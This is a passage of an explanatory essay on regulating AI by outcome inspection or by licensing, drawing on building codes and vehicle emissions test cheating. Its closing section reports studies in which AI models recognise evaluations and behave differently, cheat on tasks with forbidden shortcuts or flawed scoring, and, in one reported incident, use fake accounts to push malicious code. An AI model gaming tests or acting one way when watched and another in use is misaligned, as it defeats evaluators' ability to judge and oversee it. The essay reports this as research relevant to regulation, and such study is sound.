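# Inspecting AI deployments by outcome or licensing who may hold models

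## Checking products and licensing holders

Governments regulate both cars and drivers. In the European Union, a national authority must approve the design of a new model before the maker can sell it. In the United States, the maker certifies that the car meets federal safety standards, and the regulator tests samples and can order a recall. These checks don't restrict who may buy the car, but anyone who wants to drive it on a public road needs a licence, which the authorities grant after a test and can withdraw after serious offences.

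Most schemes for controlling a dangerous technology lean towards one of two designs. Outcome inspection checks a finished product, its use or its effects, but does not specify who may own the technology behind it. Possession licensing allows only approved people or organisations to hold, receive or use a capability. The choice between them has been disputed for artificial intelligence (AI) since at least 2023, when the head of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, asked the US Senate for a licensing agency. It became a practical matter in 2026, when the US government restricted two models from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic.

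### Two separate questions

The AI debate often conflates what a regulator checks with when the check happens. A regulator can check the product, how someone uses it, or the person or organisation that holds it, and can do so before or after release. Both products and holders can need advance permission. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears many medical devices before anyone may sell them, while the Federal Select Agent Program, the American scheme for dangerous pathogens and toxins, gives advance permission to the holder. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites the program as a precedent for AI: most people who possess, use or transfer the listed agents must register with the government, follow handling rules and submit to inspections.

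| What the regulator checks | Before release or use | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Clearance of a medical device | Recall of a faulty car |
| Use | Permission to fly a drone near an airport | Prosecution for fraud, whatever tool the offender used |
| Holder | Permission to possess a dangerous pathogen | Inspection of the laboratory, or loss of its permission |

The word "licence" does not settle which row a scheme belongs in. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, treat the FDA's clearance of AI-enabled medical devices as a licensing scheme for AI that already exists, although what the agency approves is the device. They also mention pesticides, which American makers "register" with an environmental regulator that weighs costs and benefits before it agrees, so that registration there works as a licence. Proposals in Congress in 2023 were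 just as mixed. As Guha and colleagues describe them, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley wanted an independent body to license companies that deploy sophisticated general-purpose models or high-risk AI, while Senators Warren and Graham would have licensed companies above a certain number of users and level of sales. OpenAI was fairly obscure before ChatGPT, and Guha and colleagues doubt that a test based on market size would catch the next such company. (The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a proposal for entity-based regulation, which covers a large developer's conduct as a whole instead of its models or their uses.)

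Product rules also differ in how much they specify. A prescriptive standard fixes the method, material or design, while a performance standard sets the result and leaves the method to the maker. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, gives an example of a performance standard in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024). Tickle Me Elmo, a battery-powered toy that giggled when touched, gave off a weak radio signal, so it had to meet the FCC's criteria for interference, but the toymaker could decide how to build it.

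A performance standard needs a test that resembles real use. Guha and colleagues note that engineers design crash tests to imitate common road accidents. This is possible because cars have a well-known purpose.

### One model behind many products

An AI model is a long list of numbers, called weights. Training starts with random numbers and repeatedly adjusts them slightly so that the output moves closer to a target, which for a language model is usually the next word of a text. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (Howard, 2024) prints the first ten weights of Llama 3 70B, a Meta model, to show how inert they look; they are small decimals such as 0.0005. A program of under 300 lines multiplies the weights with numbers that represent the user's words. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Developers of open-weight models let anyone download the weights.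 Some laws set thresholds by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

Deployment means putting an AI system to use, either for the public or inside the company that made it (internal deployment). ChatGPT is a system, and the model is a component of it. The EU's AI Act also distinguishes models from systems, though LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* calls the distinction somewhat artificial.

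The distinction matters because general-purpose models can do many kinds of task, and developers can build them into many products. Altman's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023) listed what customers were doing with GPT-4 within months of its release. Khan Academy was piloting a tutor for schoolchildren, Morgan Stanley had a search tool for its financial advisers, Stripe was looking for fraud, and Harvey was drafting legal documents. An education regulator and a financial regulator could each inspect the product in their own field without examining the weights that both products share. Thousands of other products can use the same weights, and a flaw in the weights may surface in all of them. Yet a regulator who examines the model directly has to judge it without knowing how it will be used. Guha and colleagues borrow the word "taskless" for such models and ask how anyone would write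 a pre-release standard for one.

Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the consultancy Gladstone AI, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that nobody can count the end uses of a system like ChatGPT. He compared regulating such a model use by use to a losing game of whac-a-mole, at least for the more extreme risks (openparliament.ca). A commentary in Fortune (2026) responds to the same difficulty by recommending continuous evaluation in real use, modeled on the rules for driving and medical practice, because no certifier can foresee what a system will do with a tool that does not exist yet.

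The weights can also change after a check. Howard describes a version of the Chinese model Qwen 2 72B that had been fine-tuned, or trained further, for about 0.03% of the original training time. The original called Taiwan an inseparable part of China and dismissed reports of detention camps in Xinjiang as lies. The altered version called Taiwan a sovereign state with a disputed status and described the detention of a million or more people. Inspectors who approved the original would have learned little about how the altered version behaves.

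### The case for regulating use

Jeremy Howard, who co-developed an influential early method for training language models, set out the use-based position in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (July 2023), a reply to Anderljung and colleagues. Nobody can guarantee that a computer or a pen will never be used for harm, and Howard thinks the same is true of a model that can attempt nearly anything. He concludes that a regulator can ensure a model is safe only by denying the public access to its weights and limiting them to a narrow, supervised service. The companies that run the service would keep full access. Howard expects everyone who wants power or money to seek that access by theft, by bribery, or by spending the roughly $100 million he thought it would cost to train a rival model. He fears a society where a few groups hold a technology that everyone else can use only on their terms.

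Howard would regulate applications, above all the high-risk ones, and hold the person who does the harm liable. Willison (2024) reprinted a passage in which Howard names healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure as the places to start. Some of his measures would apply before any harm occurs. He wants operators to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, with audits in advance for some connections. His 2024 essay criticizing a Californian bill on large models distinguishes release (handing over the weights and code) from deployment (running a system that uses them). He argues that lawmakers should regulate deployment, including internal deployment, but not release.

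Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in technology start-ups, takes the same side but focuses more on competition. *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault, 2025), written for the firm, argues that the law punishes a person who attacks someone with a hammer but has no special rules for making hammers. Congress likewise put no duties on the protocols that carry web pages and email, and held users and developers accountable for what they did with them. Perault thinks rules on how to build a model would cost a start-up far more than a company with dozens of lawyers, and would not help a victim of AI-assisted fraud. He would rather enforce existing law better, for instance by giving prosecutors technical training. His history fits computers and the internet, but it leaves out cars, aircraft and medicines, where governments regulate how companies make the products as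 well as what people do with them.

In *IEEE Spectrum* in February 2026, John deVadoss argued for regulating the use of AI and sorted uses into tiers of risk. IBM had proposed a tiered scheme to the Senate in May 2023. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the hearing, the company's chief privacy officer, Christina Montgomery, called it "precision regulation". It would apply the strictest rules to the uses with the greatest risk to people, define clearly what counts as high-risk, require disclosure to consumers that they are dealing with AI, and require impact assessments for high-risk uses. Senator Mazie Hirono was unconvinced. She said the same tool that writes a joke can help with election fraud, and she did not see how a rule about uses would separate the two. Under questioning from Senator Lindsey Graham, Montgomery conceded that some AI tools might need a licence.

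### The case for licences

At the same hearing, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked for control in advance. He proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. Models would have to pass specific tests before deployment, including one for whether a model can copy itself and escape, and independent auditors would verify the results. Altman thought a compute threshold would be the easiest way to decide who needs a licence, but he preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, such as manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. He said the scheme was meant for the much more powerful models he expected, not those of 2023. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked whether the law should forbid a dangerous capability as such or only the harmful act, Altman said he wanted both forbidden.

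Two years later, Altman had changed his position. Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) reports that he told senators in May 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, saw a wider shift at that hearing, where several industry leaders defended themselves against regulation more forcefully than before. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reports that Altman said in September 2026 that he had expected Congress to pass a basic framework after his first appearance. He attributed its failure to do so partly to the speed of the technology.

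Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, worked out the licensing idea in more detail. They distinguish a licence to deploy a frontier model widely from a licence to develop one. Like drug approval, the deployment licence would let a developer offer a model to the public after showing that it meets safety standards. They doubt that this would be enough for models capable of large-scale harm. Someone could steal or leak the weights before deployment. Companies also use models internally and try them out on a small scale before launch, and may never launch some of them. A development licence could therefore require protection against theft and a risk assessment before a training run begins. In a footnote they add that either kind of licence could apply to the activity or the entity, so their proposal spans the product and holder rows of the table.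 They would reserve licensing for the highest-risk activities, and thought it could be excessive for the systems of 2023.

Howard called Anderljung and colleagues' argument for regulating development a non sequitur, saying that a model cannot do harm until someone uses it. But Howard also wants the law to cover internal deployment, and use inside the company is part of what worries Anderljung and colleagues about development. They still disagree over whether a developer should need permission to train a powerful model or to publish its weights. They also draw different conclusions from fine-tuning. Howard thinks it shows that no one can vouch for a released model, so the law should regulate uses. Anderljung and colleagues see a reason to act before release, because people who obtain the weights can get around the safeguards.

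Wheeler bases his objection to licences on his experience running one of the largest federal licensing programmes, the FCC's, with more than three million licences for radio frequencies. He writes that a licence is first of all an act of exclusion. Broadcasters accepted duties of fairness and diversity in return for their licences, and over the years they got those duties weakened or removed while the licences still protected them from competitors. He also expects evasion, because he thinks open-weight models make "pirate AI" as easy as pirate radio, and the FCC once shut down a pirate station that consisted of a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. The comparison with radio is limited, since two stations cannot share a frequency and the FCC has to turn applicants away, whereas an AI agency could license everyone who meets the standard. Meeting it may still cost more than a small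 firm can pay. Guha and colleagues cite an estimate of $985 million as the median cost of bringing a new drug to market, and Anderljung and colleagues themselves suggest subsidies for smaller developers.

Guha and colleagues are more troubled by the expertise a licensing agency would need. Its staff would have to set criteria, judge applications, watch for violations and revoke licences, and they have significant concerns about whether the government could hire, train and keep such people. Developers update their models often, so the agency would also have to decide which updates need a new licence. As training methods improve, more developers would cross any fixed capability threshold, and the queue for licences would lengthen. The FDA, with decades of practice, took a median of 10.1 months on standard drug applications in 2018. Guha and colleagues reason from existing agencies, and a well-funded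 new one might do better.

Wheeler calls Altman's 2023 proposal two-thirds right. He would keep the agency and the safety standards, drop the licence, and apply the standards to every provider, large or small. His models are rules about effects, such as food safety standards and the earthquake and energy provisions of building codes. His agency would need many of the same scarce experts as a licensing agency.

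## Building codes: inspecting what was built

Wheeler's models for AI rules include building codes, which are among the older forms of outcome inspection. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2004) traces the idea of a performance standard back to the Code of Hammurabi, which required a housebuilder to "make the walls solid" but did not specify how. A modern code covers matters such as structure, fire, damp and wiring, and local officials check each building against it. Some trades need a licence, but officials approve the building itself, and anyone may own a building.

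### One house, from plans to occupancy

In a typical American town, the builder of a house sends drawings and specifications to the local building department, whose staff compare them with the code and issue a permit. An inspector then visits at fixed stages, first to check the trenches and steel before the builder pours the foundations, and later the frame, pipes and wiring before insulation and plasterboard cover them. After a final visit, the department issues a certificate of occupancy, which is required before anyone may legally live in the house.

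Inspectors have to make the visits in this order because finishing a house covers its structure. Metal straps between the roof and the walls help keep the roof on in a hurricane, but once the walls are closed, nobody can see the straps without cutting a hole. An inspector who came only at the end could test the smoke alarms and measure the stairs, but would have to take the builder's word for most of the structure.

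Most codes mix prescriptive and performance standards. A code may specify the size and spacing of the nails in a roof, but also accept another fastening that resists the same wind. Coglianese and colleagues call such provisions equivalency clauses. They let a small builder use the specified method without hiring an engineer, and let a large builder try something cheaper. Coglianese and colleagues searched for systematic studies comparing the results of performance standards and other rules, and found none.

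### Evidence from hurricanes

The best evidence that codes work comes from Florida, where storms often test them. Hurricane Andrew struck in 1992, destroyed 25,000 homes, damaged four times as many and put 11 insurance companies out of business, according to The Journalist's Resource. The hurricane also exposed decades of poor construction. Florida replaced its local codes with a single strict code, which became law in 2001, and seven hurricanes followed in 2004 and 2005.

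Simmons, Czajkowski and Done (2018), in *Economic Effectiveness of Implementing a Statewide Building Code*, used what insurers paid out after storms from 2001 to 2010 to compare houses built under the new code with older ones. They found that the code cut windstorm losses by up to 72%, that each dollar of added building cost avoided six dollars of loss, and that the extra cost paid for itself in about eight years. Newer houses have less worn roofs regardless of the code, so any such comparison has to allow for that.

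In *Demonstrating the Intensive Benefit to the Local Implementation* (Czajkowski, Simmons and Done, 2017), the same three researchers tested whether local enforcement also reduced losses, using a commercial rating of how strong each locality's code is and how well officials enforce it. The statewide code explained most of the reduction, but good enforcement reduced losses further. The International Code Council, in *The Florida Building Code Story*, puts that further reduction at 15–25%. The council publishes the model codes that American governments adopt, so it has an interest in the answer.

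The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA)'s *Building Codes Save* (2020) modelled damage from floods, earthquakes and hurricane winds to 18.1 million buildings constructed since 2000, with and without modern codes. It estimated that the codes save about $1.6 billion a year nationally, including $1.1 billion in wind damage, and projected savings of $132 billion for 2000 to 2040. Only about half of the buildings showed any saving, according to Security Magazine's *FEMA publishes loss prevention and natural disaster study*. FEMA estimates that Florida accounts for more than $1 billion of the annual saving, which is most of the national total.

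FEMA also estimates that hurricane protection adds $4,500 to the cost of a $300,000 house and avoids $1,600 of losses a year. At that rate it would pay for itself in under three years, compared with the eight years that Simmons and colleagues calculated from insurance data. The two calculations do not cover the same houses, but the gap lends some support to the National Association of Home Builders, which argued in *FEMA Study Shows Resilience Value of Building Codes but Understates Cost Impact* (2020) that FEMA's cost estimates were too low. Potter (2026), in *How Do Building Codes Affect the Price of Housing?*, thinks codes are almost certainly the biggest regulatory driver of housing costs. The case for a strict code is strong on a hurricane coast and weaker where the hazard is rare.

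### New Zealand's leaky buildings

On 1 January 1993 New Zealand switched to a performance-based building code. Builders had complained for years about the old rules, which 19 government departments administered under more than 30 Acts and which left little room for cheaper methods. Under the new law, a builder could either follow an official "cook-book" design, which the local council had to accept, or propose an "alternative solution", which the council would approve if it was "satisfied on reasonable grounds" that the design would perform. Private certifiers could compete with councils for the checking work.

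Mediterranean-style houses then became fashionable, with enclosed balconies, smooth cladding fixed straight to a timber frame, and no eaves. Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry* explains that they leaked because much of New Zealand's heavy rain comes with wind that drives it into cracks and joints, and many of the walls had no cavity through which the water could drain. From 1995 the frames were often made of untreated timber, which rots faster. The official inquiry saw framing that had rotted out within two years of construction (Hunn, Bond and Kernohan, 2002, *Report of the Overview Group on the Weathertightness of Buildings*).

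Other houses took far longer to show damage. *Weathertightness, Economic Loss, Equity and Remedies* (Mosley, 2025) describes a complex of 61 townhouses in Auckland, built around 2000 after private inspectors had approved the work. The systemic defects were discovered in 2024. By then, some of the structure had decayed so badly that parts of it were no longer safe to use.

An inspection at the right moment could have caught many of the defects, but the law did not require one. Hunn and colleagues found little evidence that anyone checked the flashings (the strips that keep water out of joints) before the cladding went on. Several people told them that inspection fees were too low to pay for this check. Some councils judged their staff by how fast they issued consents. Inspectors concentrated on structure, where the code came with detailed criteria, rather than on moisture and durability, where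 its clauses were vague. They also relied heavily on appraisals of individual cladding products, although most of the problems came from how builders joined the products.

The moisture clause was also narrow. Its stated aim was to protect people from illness or injury caused by damp, and Hunn and colleagues thought it should have covered the building's durability as well. Cary Coglianese calls this kind of mistake tunnel vision in The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*. His example is an American rule requiring child-resistant medicine containers. Adults also found the containers hard to open, so many left them open, and the risk of child poisoning rose.

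In 2002 Hunn and colleagues guessed that repairs to apartments from the previous decade might cost NZ$120–240 million, which some people told them was too high. Seven years later the accountancy firm PricewaterhouseCoopers put the cost for all dwellings at NZ$11.3 billion, based on an estimate of 42,000 failures, with a range of 22,000 to 89,000. Some of the increase is because the first figure covered only apartments, and the rest reflects how little anyone could know about rot hidden inside walls. Owners also had reason to keep quiet, since publicity would lower the value of their homes, and confidential settlements kept many cases out of the public record.

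Many owners could not recover their losses from the people who had caused them. Hunn and colleagues found ample evidence of developers who liquidated their companies as soon as a project was complete. New Zealand's courts allowed owners to sue councils for negligent inspection, and a liable party could have to pay the share of others who had disappeared. Councils can raise money through local taxes, so they were often what Layton calls the "last person standing". The law also bars claims after ten years, which leaves the Auckland townhouse owners with no legal remedy for repairs that Mosley puts at NZ$12.2–18.3 million.

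People still disagree about how much of this was the fault of performance standards. The minister responsible said in 2002 that the inquiry had found no leaks in any building that complied with the code, and that the difficulty was in determining when a building complied (Scoop's *Building report 'sobering' says Minister*). This is a weak defence, since the purpose of inspection is to establish compliance. Peter May, who studies regulation, took a middle position in a 2003 article that Layton quotes. He noted that similar leaks had appeared in British Columbia and the United States under quite different rules. He thought the problem would also have arisen under New Zealand's old system, but would very likely have been noticed and dealt with before it became a crisis. In *Regulatory regimes and accountability* (May, 2007), he found gaps in accountability in results-based regulation of buildings,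 food and nuclear plants.

Layton suspects that the reform's net harm was less than the NZ$11.3 billion. He converts the sum to 1991 prices, which halves it, and discounts it at 8% a year because the repairs come later. He also removes tax and the homes that would have leaked anyway, and adds something for other buildings, which leaves NZ$1.43 billion. Builders put up NZ$77.4 billion worth of buildings between 1993 and 2005, so a productivity gain of about 1.8% from freer methods would have covered the loss. However, Layton discounts the repairs but not the construction. If construction was spread evenly over those years, discounting it in the same way raises the required gain to about 3.3%. Layton admits that the actual gain is hard to quantify. Even if it covered the loss, the savings on construction often went to different people from those who later paid for repairs.

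New Zealand replaced the regime in 2004 with a more conservative one that is still performance-based, but this has not ended the problem. BRANZ (2020), the country's building research organisation, cited several studies that had found leaks in houses less than ten years old.

### Grenfell Tower

In June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people. A recent refurbishment had covered the building with panels made of 3 mm of polyethylene, a combustible plastic, between two thin sheets of aluminium. The public inquiry found that these panels were the main reason the flames spread so fast. The building regulations required external walls to resist the spread of fire adequately, a performance standard that Grenfell's walls did not meet.

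*The testing and marketing of key products* (Moore-Bick, Akbor and Istephan, 2024) traces the panels to their French manufacturer, Arconic. Arconic sold them as flat sheets. A second company folded the sheets into hanging trays called cassettes, and a third installed them. Fire tests therefore had to use the panels in the form they would take on a wall. Arconic later tried to justify its sales partly with a 1997 test of a panel with a different core and coating. In July 2006 its British sales representative warned senior colleagues that the certificate from that test did not apply to the newer panel, and admitted that the company had given customers certificates for the wrong products. The inquiry found no sign that Arconic then arranged the missing tests. In 2008 the British Board of Agrément, a commercial certifier, issued a certificate for the panel, and in 2014 Arconic sent it to the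 cladding contractor to support the panel's use on Grenfell Tower.

The inquiry concluded that Arconic had "deliberately concealed" from the market the true extent of the danger, and that Celotex, which made the insulation behind the panels, had embarked on a "dishonest scheme" (Inside Housing's *Systematic dishonesty by product manufacturers very significant reason for Grenfell's deadly cladding*). The inquiry also criticised certifiers and a leading test laboratory.

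More site visits would have helped less here than in New Zealand, because an inspector can see a missing flashing but can't tell how a panel burns by looking at it. The inspector has to rely on a certificate, the certifier relies on test data, and much of that data comes from the manufacturer. Everyone knew who the manufacturer was, but that did not help much either. Three Arconic witnesses in France and Germany refused to testify, citing a French law against disclosing commercial information to foreign proceedings, although the French government thought the law did not apply.

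### Could AI inspectors work the same way?

A building inspector in Florida knows how roofs fail, because storms have torn off many of them and insurers have counted the damage. The inspector can look at the frame before the walls are closed up, and the finished house has a fixed address and a registered owner. In New Zealand, cladding failed in a way that builders did not expect, and often nobody looked in time. Many of the developers were gone by the time the owners found the rot.

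An AI product with a narrow purpose has some of Florida's advantages. If a tool drafts legal documents, for example, lawyers can recognize a bad draft, such as one that cites a nonexistent case. The tool produces many drafts, so its mistakes recur, and a regulator could count them much as Simmons and colleagues counted insurance losses. The seller has customers and an address, although it could also liquidate, as the developers did, unless the law required insurance. Access is harder, because a company that builds on another firm's model can show an inspector its own instructions, data and tests, but not how the supplier trained the model. Like Grenfell's cladding contractor, it has a certificate for a component that someone else made. Even an honest certificate would not be enough, because a model, like a cladding panel, behaves differently depending on how it is built in.

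A general-purpose model has an open-ended range of uses, so it can fail in an open-ended range of ways. Rare disasters, unlike everyday errors, do not recur often enough to study. Coglianese and colleagues explain that a regulator then has to predict performance instead of measuring it. Simulations cannot cover every scenario, and firms tend to read the results in their own favour, which one participant in the workshop behind their article called "legitimate self-delusion". Coglianese and colleagues suggest that it may be better to prescribe the design where the risk is high and an existing technology is known to work. Building codes can do this by requiring roof straps. No component is known to make a general-purpose model safe, so a prescriptive code for AI could require little beyond procedures and security.

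The development licence that Anderljung and colleagues proposed would give governments an occasion to send inspectors into a developer's offices during training. But a half-trained model is a list of numbers, and an inspector can't see a dangerous ability in it as they could see a missing strap in a building. The visit would consist mostly of running tests and reading the developer's records. That could still be worthwhile, especially if the inspectors ran the tests themselves, since the false assurance at Grenfell came from data that the manufacturers controlled.

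The developer of a model that runs only on the developer's own computers is easy to find. Once the developer publishes the weights, anyone can hold a copy and alter it, and no inspector can check every copy. In either case, harm that appeared years later would be difficult to deal with. Developers replace models far more often than owners replace houses, so if a defect took 24 years to surface, as one did in Auckland, the model would probably be gone by then, and perhaps the company too. Compulsory insurance would leave someone to pay, but insurers need to know what they are covering. *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* makes this point about New Zealand, where neither insurance nor the courts did well at identifying and pricing the main causes of the leaks.

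## Vehicle emissions tests and products that recognise the test

A cladding panel burns the same way in a fire test as in a real fire if it is mounted the same way. An engine controlled by a computer can be less consistent, because the computer can use one setting for the test and another for the road. In the 1990s, American regulators accused makers of heavy diesel engines of passing emissions tests this way, and in 2015 they accused Volkswagen of it too.

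### How a car can recognise its test

For many years, Europe's official test was the New European Driving Cycle, which *Corrective Policy and Goodhart's Law* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2016) describes. In a laboratory, a professional driver took the car through fixed sequences of speeds and accelerations on a dynamometer, a kind of treadmill for cars. One sequence imitated city driving and another imitated highway driving. The laboratory collected the tailpipe gases and calculated fuel consumption from them. American laboratories also test cars on rollers, but with different cycles.

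The fixed series makes results comparable across cars and laboratories, but also makes the test easy to recognise. The wheels turn on rollers while nobody steers, and the speeds follow a published timetable. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), Volkswagen's software checked the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. When these matched the test, the engine ran with its pollution controls fully on.

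### Truck engines in the 1990s and Volkswagen in 2015

In the 1990s, makers of heavy truck engines had to meet an emissions limit in a laboratory test that ran each engine at more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque and averaged the results. The engines passed, but the EPA alleged that after some time on the open road, their computers switched to a setting that improved performance and fuel economy but polluted more. In 1998 it sued the leading makers over about 1.3 million engines. The makers disputed that they had installed illegal "defeat devices", but settled for $83 million, the most the agency had ever collected in an enforcement action. Coglianese and Nash, in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, put the excess pollution at more than a million tons of nitrogen oxides, which help to form ozone. They cite an estimate that this equalled the output of 65 million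 extra cars a year, and say it may have contributed to more than 4,100 early deaths.

Volkswagen's diesel cars followed the same pattern for nearly seven years, emitting up to 40 times the legal limit on the road. About 11 million cars worldwide had software that recognised the test, roughly half a million of them in the United States. Regulators discovered the software only after a small non-profit group paid a university researcher to test two Volkswagens on the road, as Cary Coglianese recounts in The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*. The researcher used portable instruments and did not need Volkswagen's permission.

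After a measurement on the road exposed the problem, the EPA and its Californian counterpart questioned Volkswagen for more than a year, and the company blamed technical faults. American emissions rules, unlike the federal safety rules for cars, require official approval before sale, and the two agencies refused to approve the next year's diesels without a proper explanation. Only then, in September 2015, did Volkswagen admit the cheat, and it later faced a $14.7 billion judgment.

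Coglianese argues from these cases that the freedom a performance standard gives makers is worthwhile only if they reach the required result. If they don't, their savings may harm the public. He concludes that such a standard can only be as good as the regulator's ability to monitor outcomes. He would keep performance standards, but he wants regulators to plan from the start for how firms will use the freedom. A bad test can do harm even when nobody cheats. American makers designed their first airbags to pass a crash test with a dummy the size of an average man, and the airbags killed children and smaller adults in otherwise minor accidents.

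### Gaming without fraud

Reynaert and Sallee studied carbon dioxide, which depends directly on how much fuel a car burns. They obtained records from a Dutch company whose customers pay for fuel with a card and type in their odometer reading at the pump. After removing unreliable entries, they had about 24 million fuel stops by 266,616 drivers in 2,696 types of car. For each stop they calculated the litres used per 100 kilometres and compared this with the car's official rating.

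Cars released in the late 1990s used about 12% more fuel on the road than their official ratings, and those released in 2014 used almost 55% more. Most of the increase came after 2007, when the European Union announced a strict limit on average carbon emissions and several countries began to tie car taxes to the ratings. Official consumption fell from 6.2 litres per 100 km in 2006 to under 4 in 2014, while consumption on the road fell only from 6.5 litres to 5.9 after 2008. Reynaert and Sallee estimate that about 65% of the apparent improvement was false. At $40 per ton of carbon, they value the missing reductions at $1.2 billion a year across Europe from 2010 to 2014.

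The drivers mostly had company cars and may not drive like other people, but this would distort the trend only if the difference changed over time. The gap also grew when the researchers controlled for the model of car and the date of driving, and when they looked only at cars in their first year. All ten brands they compared showed a large increase, and the gaps were biggest at Renault, Toyota and Ford.

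Makers could do much of this without breaking the rules, which did not expressly forbid submitting a modified car. According to press and industry accounts, they removed optional equipment to save weight, took off the side mirrors, taped over the seams in the bodywork and overinflated the tyres. Outside laboratories ran the tests, but the car makers paid them. The data are not enough to determine how much each trick contributed, or to rule out that some makers also calibrated engines for the test cycle.

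The title of the study refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reynaert and Sallee turn this into a model. Let *g* be the gap between a car's true fuel consumption and its rating. A firm widens the gap until the cost of widening it further, *h*′(*g*), equals what it gains:

*h*′(*g*) = *λD* + (*p* − *c*)(1 − *α*)*β*|*D*′|

Here *D* is the number of cars sold, and *λ* is what the firm saves per car under the standard when the rating improves by one unit. The remaining terms give the profit from buyers who believe the rating. In these terms, *p* − *c* is the profit per car, 1 − *α* is the share of the gap that buyers do not detect, *β* converts fuel consumption into lifetime cost, and |*D*′| is how strongly sales respond to that cost. Before Europe regulated carbon, *λ* was zero, so firms exaggerated only to profit from these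 buyers. A stricter standard raises *λ*, which widens the gap.

Buyers had little reason to object. In Reynaert and Sallee's simulation, exaggerating fuel economy by 5% costs buyers about €25 per car when there is no regulation. When a regulation demands a 5% improvement and every firm fakes it, buyers gain about €200 per car compared with honest compliance, because the cars are cheaper to make. The loss falls on everyone affected by the extra carbon. A fuel tax would avoid this problem because drivers pay it on the fuel they burn. Howard favours liability for harm done with AI, which resembles the tax in that it depends on what happened rather than on a test score.

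### How well testing on the road has worked

Since 2017 the EU has required new car models to pass an emissions test on public roads, with instruments attached to the tailpipe. At first the rules allowed 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides. In later roadside measurements, diesels approved under these rules had much lower emissions than those approved just before the rules took effect, so the change reduced pollution.

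The EU also replaced the old driving cycle and has required fuel meters in new cars since 2021. The European Commission reported in 2024 that petrol and diesel cars registered in 2021 used about 20% more fuel than their ratings, a much smaller gap than 55%. But plug-in hybrids, which run on a battery or petrol, emitted about three and a half times their rated carbon dioxide, mainly because drivers charged them less often than the test assumed.

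The American settlement of 1998 led to emissions limits that applied to trucks on the road. But the test counted only certain driving conditions and left out most slow city traffic. The EPA later acknowledged that it assessed less than a tenth of the data from a typical truck. On-road testing therefore works about as well as its definition of normal driving, and regulators have to keep revising that definition. Coglianese and Nash ask for this continuing search for evasion, and they think the truck case should have prepared the EPA for Volkswagen.

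### AI models that recognise an evaluation

AI developers and governments also test models before release, often by giving a model an invented task and watching what it does. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably in such a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, examined evaluation awareness and related trends in a December 2026 report. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it.

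The 96% figure counts runs in which the model considered the possibility, whether or not it acted on it. Anthropic has published a narrower measure. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity reviews each test transcript, and a judge scores how far awareness of the test shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post by cheema (2026) on the forum LessWrong, reports that 43% of transcripts scored high for Mythos 5.2, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. The post complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

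Anthropic concedes that the problem weakens its evidence. In June 2026 it wrote that evaluation awareness in the earlier Mythos 5 was significant and "not always verbalized", so reading the model's written reasoning would not reveal all of it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe". According to cheema, the company accepts that this awareness affects its confidence in a model's safety.

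A small experiment suggests how large the effect could be. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a forbidden shortcut and found that it cheated in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the instructions began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The previous version, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, with extra safeguards on Fable, so the result is probably relevant to Mythos as well. peralice spent only a couple of days on the experiment and calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 almost never cheated on most of the post's other traps, but it did cheat on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring system, so a regulator who had seen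 only the traps would have thought it much more honest than it was.

Models can also behave worse in tests than in real work. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), an OpenAI study, found this in all six models when it compared how AI agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real work. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose improved its results, and giving it a false purpose made them worse. This may explain why peralice's single line had such an effect, since it described what the benchmark measured. Because the bias can go either way, a regulator can't correct for evaluation awareness by marking every score down.

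After an incident in AISI's own testing, Anthropic and AISI both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The two disagree about why newer models behaved better. Training could have improved, or the newer models may have been more aware of the test. Models can also mistake real situations for tests. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the real people it was targeting were part of a simulation.

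### A programmed cheat and a learned one

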